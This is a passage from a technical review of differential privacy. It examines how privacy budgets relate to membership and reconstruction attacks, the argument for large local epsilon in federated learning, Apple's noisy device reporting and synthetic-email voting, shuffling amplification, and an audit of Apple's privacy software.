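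Arcolezi and Gambs use such formulas to tune four randomizers. They keep ε fixed and change another setting, such as how many values each report lists, to better balance attack success against estimation error. The tuned versions reduced attack success substantially while staying competitive in accuracy. But the formulas assume the attacker sees a single report and has no background knowledge. An attacker who knows which values are common, or who sees several related answers, can succeed more often than the formulas predict. The tests also cover frequency estimates rather than trained models.

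### Attackers who are unsure about the data

In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation for why attacks fail at large ε. The central definition of differential privacy protects a person even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Lowy and colleagues assume an attacker who has a list of 2n people and knows only that a random half of them are in the training set. Their measure, practical membership privacy, applies the usual e^ε bound to the outputs with and without the target person, averaged over all possible halves.

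An algorithm that satisfies ordinary ε-differential privacy always satisfies the new measure with the same ε or a smaller one. In one example, the new value was ε/75, so an ordinary ε of 7.5 corresponded to a practical value of 0.1. An ordinary ε of 7.5 would allow a worst-case attacker to be right 99.9% of the time, but the practical value of 0.1 limits the less informed attacker to 52.5%.

The size of the reduction depends on the data. When people's records are similar, swapping one person for another hardly changes the output, and the practical epsilon approaches zero. In a simulation with normally distributed data, it fell from about 28.5 to 2.14, which still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time. Extreme outliers help a worst-case attacker who knows exactly which ones are present, but they make it harder for an attacker without that knowledge to isolate the target person's effect.

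These results come from very small problems. The simulations with the 28.5 figure and the extreme outliers used training sets of six records, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. Other simulations used 100 records to estimate an average with Gaussian noise, and none involved a neural network. Lowy and colleagues do not propose their measure as a replacement for differential privacy. An attacker's uncertainty can shrink as more information is released, so the measure's values for several releases cannot be safely added together the way ordinary ε values can.

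The paper's most important result for local privacy is a corollary showing that the new measure is equivalent to the ordinary definition when the dataset contains only one record. A collector looking at one person's noisy report is in this position, and uncertainty about other people's data does not make that report harder to read. The theory may help explain why outsiders fail to find members in a model trained on many noisy records, but it does not justify relying on a large ε for protection against the collector.

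### Choosing noise by attack risk

An organisation that finds ε hard to interpret could instead choose the risk it will accept and calculate the noise from that. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) develop methods for this in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*. Unlike Lowy and colleagues, they still assume that the attacker knows all the other records.

Practitioners usually fix ε and δ, find the noise that satisfies them and then convert the pair into a limit on attack success. This adds more noise than necessary, because a single pair describes only part of how a mechanism behaves. Kulynych and colleagues instead compute the full trade-off between false alarms and missed members for the best possible attack, then search for the least noise that meets a chosen limit, such as the maximum share of members an attacker may detect at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their method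 needed as little as half the noise for the same risk, and it raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when they trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

A limit on average attack accuracy can miss mechanisms that expose some members with certainty. If a mechanism publishes each member's record with probability 10% and otherwise reveals nothing, the best attacker is right 55% of the time on average. That is the same as for randomized response at ε = 0.2, so a company that limited only the average would treat the two mechanisms as equally safe. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker can detect only 1.2% of members under randomized response, while the other mechanism exposes at least 10% with no false alarms.

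Measuring the risk directly brings no gain for a single yes-or-no answer protected by randomized response, because ε already describes the best attack exactly. It can help when a record has many entries with a small budget each. For example, if two purchase records differ in all 600 entries at ε = 0.1 each, the total budget of 60 would allow a collector to tell them apart with near certainty, but the best attack is right only 89% of the time. If two hospital records differ in every entry at ε = 1 each, the best attack is almost never wrong, so direct measurement does not show that budget to be any safer.

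## The argument that a large epsilon still prevents reconstruction

The membership attacks in the previous section targeted finished models, so they did not test whether a large ε protects people from the party that receives their noisy data. Bhowmick and colleagues, of Apple's machine learning privacy team, argued in 2018 that it can, if that party has no candidate records to choose between and must work out what a record contains. They conceded that a local guarantee with ε far above 1 is "almost vacuous" against an observer who only has to decide which of two known records is the true one.

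### Noise on updates instead of records

The argument concerns federated learning, where a server sends the current model to many phones, each phone computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates. The raw data stay on the phone, but the update can reveal them. In a linear model such as logistic regression, the gradient for one record is the record's input multiplied by a single number, so an unprotected update reveals the input except for its scale.

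Bhowmick and colleagues therefore have each phone randomize its model update, rather than its raw examples, before sending it. For a linear model trained on one record at a time, randomizing the update is nearly the same as randomizing the example, because randomizing the direction of the gradient also randomizes the direction of the input. The main practical difference is that noisy records can be reused, whereas a noisy update can be used for only one training step, and the phone must use more of its privacy budget for the next.

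They distinguish two observers. One is a curious insider, such as an employee who can see every noisy update but knows little about anyone's data. The other is a powerful outsider who sees the finished model and may know a great deal. They consider a small ε essentially the only effective protection against the outsider, so the server also adds central noise. The case for a large local ε applies only to the insider.

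### How prior knowledge limits reconstruction

The insider tries to guess some function of a person's data, such as a coarse version of a photograph, and succeeds if the guess falls within a chosen tolerance of the true value. A *reconstruction breach* occurs if at least one possible noisy output would let the insider succeed with probability above a threshold p. The definition covers every output, however rare, so the argument needs a pure guarantee with δ = 0.

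The argument rests on the limit from the opening section, that a report with budget ε raises the odds of any guess by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 8, the probability of a guess can therefore rise from one in a million to at most 0.3%, or from one in a thousand to at most 75%.

Blind guesses become much less likely to succeed as the data gain dimensions. Suppose the target is a list of k numbers, and the insider wants only its direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a cosine a of up to about 0.7, the probability of a guess at least that close is at most

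exp(ε + ρ₀ − k·a²/2).

The term ρ₀ measures the insider's prior knowledge and is zero if every direction seems equally likely. With k = 500, ρ₀ = 0 and a target cosine of 0.5, the limit is about four in a million at ε = 50. At ε = 63 the formula gives no limit. The permitted ε grows in proportion to k, which is why Bhowmick and colleagues consider budgets in the hundreds defensible for large records.

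Text needs different treatment because some words are far more common than others, so an insider can guess many of a user's words correctly. They recommend that a phone contribute only after its user has typed a minimum number of different words, and that ε be at most a small fraction of that number.

### How the phone randomizes an update

The randomizer, PrivUnit, works on the direction of the update. The phone handles the length separately:

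1. Split the update into its direction and its length.
2. Choose a threshold γ. With probability p, draw a random direction whose cosine with the true one is at least γ. Otherwise, draw one from all the remaining directions.
3. Rescale the result so that it equals the true direction on average.
4. Round the length at random to one of a fixed set of levels, apply randomized response to the level, and correct for the resulting bias.

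One experiment trained a network with about 3.3 million parameters on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. At ε = 500 for the direction, γ was 0.017, so the noisy direction was almost perpendicular to the true one. After rescaling, it was about 58 times as long. A single report looks nothing like the update it came from, but the average over many phones can still move the model the right way.

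*Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that no other unbiased local method has a smaller error than PrivUnit. It also replaces the approximations in the original privacy analysis with an exact condition.

For the central layer, the server shortens any noisy update that exceeds a fixed limit and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Bhowmick and colleagues calculate a central ε between 1.76 and 3 for their three largest experiments with stated central budgets. Where they specify δ, it is 10⁻⁹ for a population of 10 million. To save computing, they use smaller batches than these guarantees would require in practice. The server adds the Gaussian noise after receiving the updates, so this noise does not protect people from the insider.

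### Accuracy at large budgets

The experiments covered image classification and next-word prediction. Each phone's update used an ε of 10 for its length, in addition to the values below.

| Task | Trained parameters | Starting point | ε for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.3 million | Random | 50 to 500 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 million | Random | 100 to 5,000 |
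| Flickr photographs, 100 classes | 1.3 million | Trained on ImageNet | 50 to 5,000 |
| Next word in Reddit comments | 13.4 million | Trained on Wikipedia | 100 to 10,000 |

Bhowmick and colleagues plot the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training instead of tabulating it. They describe the results at large ε as "nearly comparable with non-private methods" and report substantial losses at smaller values. The Reddit model started at about 15.5% accuracy, so part of its ability came from pretraining.

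They also simulated logistic regression with 500 inputs and 100,000 records. Below an ε of about 63, the model did essentially no better than random guessing. For 500 inputs, the formula above also stops ruling out reconstructions with a cosine of 0.5 at about this ε. It rules out closer reconstructions up to a higher ε, about 120 for a cosine of 0.7, so there is a range in which the model can learn while a curious insider cannot recover an accurate copy. But the range is narrow for a problem of this size, and it depends on the insider having no prior knowledge.

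Central noise preserves accuracy at much smaller budgets than local noise does. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without noise. You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough*, cite an earlier federated system with local noise that lost up to 24% of its accuracy at ε = 10 and 52% at ε = 1.

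In *sqSGD*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) adopt the argument for large ε and build a randomizer that also reduces how much data each phone sends. They consider it too pessimistic to assume that an attacker already has the true record and only needs to confirm it. They state that the argument requires the attacker's prior to be little better than uniform guessing.

### What an insider may already know

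Companies that train models often hold other data about the same users, so an insider may have a list of candidates. The insider can compute the update each candidate would produce and compare it with the noisy report. In the MNIST experiment, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0006 with any given update. At ε = 50, γ is 0.0053, almost ten times as large, so the true update is easy to identify whenever PrivUnit draws from the directions near it. PrivUnit does so 62% of the time at ε = 50 and more than 99% at ε = 500. The insider could pick out the right update at these rates even from a billion unrelated candidates.

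Each update in that experiment combined 100 images, which makes a complete candidate harder to find because the insider would need all 100. But the formal bound is no stricter for a single image in the set, because it depends on the target's dimension, not the model's. A single digit has 784 pixels. Even for an insider who considers every direction equally likely, the bound at ε = 500 excludes only reconstructions with a cosine similarity above about 0.85.

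Later theory confirms the basic formula and shows how it depends on the attacker's prior knowledge. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows every training record except one. It obtains the same factor of e^ε for central training and proves that, if the attacker knows only how large the missing record can be, an ε growing more slowly than the number of dimensions is enough to prevent reconstruction. Its definition averages over the possible outputs, while the one by Bhowmick and colleagues must hold for each output. Conversely, the paper proves that protection against exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates, at a suitable level, implies ordinary differential privacy.

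Balle and colleagues suggest estimating how often the best blind guess would succeed, then deciding with the people affected what success rate is acceptable. They note that realistic attackers usually know less about the rest of the dataset than their model assumes. As with Lowy and colleagues' measure, the attacker's uncertainty helps in central training but not against an insider reading one phone's report.

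How well a large ε prevents reconstruction depends as much on the target as on the attacker. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a car photograph in which only the four-digit licence plate is private. The plate has only 10,000 possible numbers, however many pixels the photograph has. If all the numbers are equally likely beforehand, a pure differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8 limits the insider to a 23% chance of naming the right one, and ε = 12 raises that limit to 94%.

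They also tested attackers with a shortlist of ten images, one of which was in the training set. With DP-SGD at ε = 4, the attack picked the right image about 32% of the time when each training step used a random sample averaging 99% of the data, but about 15% when the sample averaged 1%. Both settings had the same ε and δ, so ε alone did not determine the risk.

### Learning one sensitive detail

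An insider may only want to know whether someone's messages mention an illness. The high dimension of the record gives no protection against a yes-or-no question, so the limits in the opening section's table apply. At ε = 8, an insider who starts from an even prior could become up to 99.97% certain of the answer.

PrivUnit still has this problem even though it adds noise in millions of dimensions. Suppose an insider knows everything behind an update except one detail, and the two possible updates have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the MNIST setting, the insider could identify the true detail by comparing the noisy report with both updates, and would be right about 66% of the time at ε = 50 and 98% at ε = 500. An insider who knows less about the rest of the data would do worse, but the guarantee at these budgets does not ensure that.

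Bhowmick and colleagues say they want to protect against accurate reconstruction, not against "arbitrary inferences" such as these. Their definition lets a system designer choose a single attribute as the target, but the bound is useful only if the insider is very unlikely to guess that attribute correctly.

### Taking part more than once

The budgets also add up across updates. The CIFAR-10 experiment ran for 200 rounds of 75 batches, with 500 images per batch, so each of the 50,000 training images contributed to about 150 updates on average. At ε = 510 per update, including the budget for the length, the total for an image would be about 76,000.

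A real system could spread the work across more phones. If each round draws 200 phones from a population of 10 million, 200 rounds use at most 40,000 phones, and few people take part twice. The problem returns if training continues for years or if only a small group of people has useful data. The central layer does not help with this problem either.

Repeated reports make reconstruction easier, but many would still be needed at the budgets used for MNIST. At ε = 500, averaging about 1,100 reports of the same update, each with fresh noise, would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the true update. In practice, the phone's update changes as the model changes between rounds, so averaging would be less effective. Checking a shortlist of candidates takes far fewer reports, often only one.

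### Attacks on noisy updates

Evidence from reconstruction attacks partly supports the argument. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker all the noisy gradients from DP-SGD and all the training examples except the target. The attacker knew only the target's size and the permitted range of its pixels. The attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Below those values, an attacker can sometimes infer membership easily without being able to reconstruct the image.

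However, the largest budgets in the experiments by Bhowmick and colleagues, 500 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, fall within these ranges. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different noise and networks, and because it is harder to reconstruct images from an update based on 100 or 500 of them than from the gradient of one. Still, it gives no reason to assume that the most accurate settings are safe.

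Adding noise also weakens attacks on language models. *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) tested two methods of recovering text from gradients. One was very successful without noise but deteriorated sharply once any was added. The other, aimed at BERT, declined more gradually, especially on film reviews.

Image attacks can compensate for some noise with better prior knowledge. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an image-generating model to recover faces from noisy gradients more accurately than earlier attacks. Such a model has already learned in detail what faces look like, so an insider who has one does not start from a uniform prior. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also recovers images, from the updates of vision models fine-tuned with a small number of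 extra weights. Its attack still works under mild noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but deteriorates noticeably at 0.1. Converting these noise levels to ε requires the rest of the privacy calculation.

A server that violates the training protocol can do more than a curious insider who follows it. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) studies an attacker who knows little more than the dimensions of the data but can alter the model. The attack reconstructs the data perfectly when no noise is added, and the paper derives limits on reconstruction quality under DP-SGD. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) extends the theory to attackers who want approximate copies of many people's data.

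You et al. report recovering recognisable images from clipped and noisy updates at a stated ε of 10. In their attack, the server adds layers to the model that pick out the main subject of each image, so that clipping destroys less useful information. Other added parts would have zero gradients without noise, which lets the attacker measure the noise and filter some of it out. They conclude that federated learning with local privacy needs stronger defences.

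The amount of noise probably explains why this result seems to contradict the theory, which allows much larger budgets. For a whole update to have ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, each number in it needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about C, the clipping limit, which is also the maximum length of the entire clipped update. If the update carried a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the typical signal in each of the 150,528 values would be at most C/388. No filter could recover a detailed picture from one such update. The tests therefore probably used less noise than a whole-update guarantee requires, or combined many updates.

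The e^ε limit holds even if a malicious server alters the model, because a correctly implemented randomizer satisfies it for every possible update. But the server can change what the update reveals. For example, it could design a model whose update points in one direction if a person has a certain illness and in a perpendicular direction otherwise. With PrivUnit in the MNIST setting, one report would then reveal the answer about 81% of the time at ε = 50 and more than 99% of the time at ε = 500.

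## Apple's use of noisy device reports to choose synthetic training text

Apple has collected locally randomized reports from iPhones and Macs since 2016, at first to count emoji, newly coined words and the like. In 2025 it described using similar reports to improve its language models. Each phone sends a noisy report of which synthetic email most resembles its owner's mail, rather than a randomized copy of the mail itself.

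### Reports on emoji, typing and browsing

Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview from the time of iOS 11, gives a privacy budget and a daily limit for six kinds of data. The last column shows their product.

| Data | ε per report | Reports per day | Total ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words (QuickType keyboard) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Search suggestions (Lookup Hints) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
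| Types of health data edited | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Websites where users want autoplay | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If each limit applies separately, someone who uses all six features can reach a total of 38 in a day. Apple keeps the reports for up to 18 months.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains how a phone reports one of 2,600 emoji:

1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each function assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions.
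2. It writes a list of 1,024 bits, with a 1 at the emoji's position and 0 everywhere else.
3. It flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 12% at ε = 4.
4. It sends the noisy list and the number of the hash function.

A typical report contains about 123 ones, at most one of which is real. Apple corrects for the known flipping rate and averages over many phones to estimate how common each emoji is. Each bit uses half the budget, as in the vector approximation method for class labels. The overview gives a different flipping probability for the same method, 1/(1 + e^ε), which would double the true ε to 8. That may be a simplification for general readers.

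### How the daily budgets add up

Before Apple published these figures, researchers had to work them out from its software. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found an ε of 1 or 2 for each item sent. The settings allowed a total ε of 16 per day for the four features Apple had first announced. The actual maximum was 6 per day on a Mac, where one of those features did not yet run, and 14 on an iPhone with iOS 10.

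The system added new privacy budget every day and carried over any unused amount. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send ten emoji reports a day, in ten languages, for two days. The system did not limit the total budget over the life of a device, so at 16 per day it would reach 5,840 after a year.

Tang and colleagues probably undercounted the privacy loss from new words. They found that the software flipped each bit with probability 1/(e² + 1) and recorded the loss as ε = 2. By Apple's formula, that flipping rate gives ε = 4, the value Apple later published. With two new words a day, the maximum daily loss on a Mac would be 10, not 6.

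Wired reported that Apple disputed many of the findings. The company said the researchers had added up privacy budgets for unrelated kinds of data, as if Apple could link all of that data to one person. It also said it builds no profiles of individuals over time and discards IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova replied that differential privacy is meant to hold even if the collector behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing.

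Korolova is right that a local guarantee shouldn't depend on people trusting Apple not to link their reports, because the protection then no longer comes from the noise alone. But Apple's point does matter to the size of the risk in practice. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired the example of a user with a one-in-a-million medical condition. After a single day at ε = 14, Apple's analysts could be about 50% sure that the user had it, if the whole daily budget were used on that one fact. At the published ε of 2 for health data, one report could raise the probability to at most seven in a million, and it would take seven linked reports to reach 50%.

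Linked reports can reveal more than how often someone uses an emoji. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* tested an attack on the emoji and web-domain method with Apple's settings. For the most vulnerable users, the attack could infer their preferred emoji skin tone and the political orientation of the news sites they were likely to visit.

Google introduced a similar system, RAPPOR, in its Chrome browser in 2014 but no longer uses it. The digital rights group Access Now explains that the browser turned text such as web addresses into short strings of bits and added noise before reporting them. According to Wired, RAPPOR had an ε of 2 per report and a lifetime limit of 8 or 9 per user, while Apple's system had no lifetime limit.

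### Choosing synthetic emails by vote

Hardly any two people write the same email, so Apple can't count emails the way it counts emoji and single words, which many people share. Apple needed realistic emails to improve features such as automatic summaries, and MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that Apple's focus on privacy had made it hard to collect enough training data.

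In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, a post from April 2025, Apple describes this procedure:

1. Apple creates a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, without using anyone's mail. One example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. It computes an embedding of each message, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length.
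3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a small sample of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic embedding closest to them.
5. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple works out which synthetic messages were chosen most often.
6. Apple uses the winners to generate training or test data. It can also write variations, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and hold another vote.

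The protections are very similar to those for Genmoji, a feature that generates custom emoji from a written description. For Genmoji, Apple polls phones on whether a particular fragment of a description has appeared on them, and a phone may send either the true answer or a random one. Apple says it sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it.

Apple attributes the idea for the email system only to "recent research". The system closely resembles Private Evolution, which Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*. According to Apple's list of talks (2025), Sivakanth Gopi of Microsoft Research presented that work at a privacy workshop Apple hosted the same year.

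Private Evolution starts with samples from an existing generative model. Each private record counts as a vote for the sample closest to it. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, favours the samples with the most votes and uses the model to generate variations on them, then repeats the process. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that nobody has to train the generative model with noise, and that the company running the model never receives the private records.

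The original method gives central privacy. Apple's version is local, because the emails stay on the phones and each phone randomizes its own vote.

### One choice instead of a whole email

Voting limits the effect of each person's record, which is what the noise has to hide. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) represents each vote as a list with a 1 for the chosen candidate and a 0 for every other. Replacing one person's record with any other can therefore move at most one vote from one candidate to another, whether the record is a ten-word note or a ten-page report.

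A vote randomized at ε = 4 has a total ε of 4, which covers every email the phone looked at, because changing any or all of them can affect only the vote. In the earlier example of a 100-word message, word-by-word noise gave a total ε of 1,000.

The loss of accuracy depends on ε and on how many people vote. Apple does not give either figure, so this example assumes that a million phones each vote for one of 1,000 synthetic emails, using the randomized response described earlier for class labels. The last column of the table gives the standard error in the estimated number of votes for an unpopular email.

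| ε per vote | Chance that the phone sends its true choice | Error in a candidate's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 18,400 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5,000 |
| 4 | 5% | 600 |
| 8 | 75% | 21 |

At ε = 4, about 95% of the reports are wrong, but an email that is the true choice of 20,000 people still stands out clearly, while one chosen by 100 people does not. With 1,000 candidates, a few unpopular emails will seem popular by chance, so a candidate needs about 2,000 real votes to stand out reliably. Lin and colleagues deal with the same problem by ignoring counts below a threshold.

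A trusted curator who counted the true votes at ε = 4 would be off by less than one vote per candidate. Local noise makes the counts far less accurate, but finding the most common topics does not require precise counts. The noise affects which synthetic emails Apple selects but does not change their text. The model therefore trains on fluent sentences instead of randomized words, and this training adds nothing to the privacy loss.

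Each further vote adds to a phone's total privacy loss. A phone that votes in ten rounds at ε = 4 has a total ε of 40. Apple could avoid this by asking different phones each time. Privacy also depends on the list of candidates. If all 1,000 choices are equally likely beforehand, a single report at ε = 4 gives an observer only 5% confidence in the true one. But a dishonest server could send just two candidates, one about cancer treatment and one about tennis, and then tell from the report with 98% confidence which was closer to the text on the phone.

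Apple gives no ε for these votes and does not report how much the synthetic emails improved its models. It does not appear to have published either figure since. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how well the votes are protected or compare the models' accuracy with that of a model trained on real mail.

### What the votes leave out

Each phone votes for whichever of the synthetic emails it receives is closest to its user's mail. It does this even if none of them is similar, and Apple does not learn that the match was poor. Later rounds can improve the match only if the model happens to generate a closer email.

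The noise also hides rare topics. In the example above, a subject that 100 people in a million write about can't be detected at ε = 4, and a language with few speakers could be lost in the same way. This is partly intentional, since the noise protects people by hiding what only a few of them write about. But it means the training data will represent common kinds of email best, and a summary tool may be least reliable for people whose mail is unusual.

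The method also loses users' actual wording. Apple had learned from earlier reports of new words that people were typing "lov" and "kno" because, it explains, they accidentally pressed the suggestion above the keyboard instead of the final letter. A language model prompted to write plausible emails would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a vote among its messages could hardly have uncovered the problem. The embedding loses further information, because two messages with the same language, topic and length may have similar embeddings even if one is polite and the other furious.

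From iOS 27, Apple also invites users to opt in to training on their real Siri data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). The article says Apple realistically needs such data to make Siri's AI work well. Furno (2026), in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l'entraînement de ses IA*, notes that Apple had previously set itself apart from competitors by never training its language models on customers' data. Real requests contain wording and unusual cases that votes miss, which may be one reason for the change.

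### Hiding one report among a million

Apple claims that it cannot link reports to people. Amplification by shuffling is a mathematical result about the privacy gained by removing that link. A shuffler collects reports that people have already randomized, removes anything that identifies the senders, and passes the reports on in random order. The recipient cannot tell who sent which report, so each person has more protection than their own noise provides.

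Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, calculate how much more. If n people each send one report with a local budget of ε₀, the shuffled list satisfies central differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8·√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ)/n) + 8·e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16·ln(2/δ))).

For a million reports with ε₀ = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the condition allows ε₀ up to 8.37, so the bound applies. The square-root term is 1.70, the last term is 0.02, and the fraction in front is almost 1. The central ε is therefore about ln(2.73), or 1.00. Ignoring δ, someone who starts out 50% sure of a person's true value and sees only the shuffled list can become at most 73% sure. Someone who knows which report is that person's can become up to 99.97% sure.

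The proof counts "clones". Suppose an observer wants to know whether Alice's true value is A or B. By the definition of local privacy, the probability that any other person sends a given report is at least e^(−ε₀) times what it would be if that person held A, and the same is true for B. The proof can therefore treat each of the other reports as having a probability of e^(−ε₀) of being a clone, meaning a report drawn at random from those that someone with A or someone with B would send. At ε₀ = 8 that probability is about one in 3,000, so a million people supply about 335 clones, roughly half of each kind. The observer has to notice one additional report among about 168 of one kind, when that number typically varies by nine by chance.

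The central ε depends heavily on the number of participants. Ten million reports at ε₀ = 8 would bring it down to 0.43, but with 100,000 reports the formula's condition fails, so it gives no bound. Lowering the local budget also reduces the central ε, to 0.20 for a million reports at ε₀ = 4. A δ of 10⁻⁶ is rather large for a million people, but reducing it to 10⁻⁸ at ε₀ = 8 raises the central ε only to 1.09.

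These figures are upper bounds, somewhat above the true values. Feldman and colleagues also provide a program that computes tighter bounds. They show that for randomized response the protection improves as the number of options grows, which would help a vote among many synthetic emails. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) connects the clone argument to an earlier method of analysis.

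### What has to be trusted

The central ε of 1 holds only if the shuffler removes identifiers, mixes the reports and does not tell the server who sent what. Phones normally encrypt the reports so that the server can read them but the shuffler cannot. The guarantee would also weaken if the server secretly controlled 900,000 of the million phones, because it could recognise their reports and set them aside, leaving Alice hidden among only 100,000. The calculation covers one report per person, so the privacy loss from daily reports still adds up, although more slowly than the local budgets would.

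In the system Apple described in 2017, its own restricted server discards IP addresses and shuffles the records, so Apple is both shuffler and collector. Shuffling can protect users from employees who see only the later stages, but not from Apple as a whole or from an intruder who reaches the first server. Only the noise added on the phone can protect users from them. At ε = 8, that noise would hardly hide the answer to a yes-or-no question, though it could still make a complete record hard to reconstruct, as Apple researchers argued when defending large privacy budgets.

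Apple's privacy guarantees also depend on its software adding noise correctly. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, tested whether the privacy software in macOS Sonoma and its successor, Sequoia, met Apple's stated guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited failed. These five handled 87% of the data collection in Sonoma and 68% in Sequoia. Every mechanism that drew its noise as floating-point numbers, the standard computer format for decimals, failed because the software generated that noise in a way already known to be insecure. The researchers also found iPhone logs that had leaked onto the public internet, and could decode some of them to recover visited websites and emoji.

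Some of the software relied on secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of many people's reports. Feldman and colleagues point out that their bound also covers such sums, because anyone with the shuffled reports could add them up. But the bound assumes that each phone adds noise first. Chourasia and colleagues found settings in which Apple had switched off the local noise, so anyone with access to the pre-aggregation logs could read the exact records.
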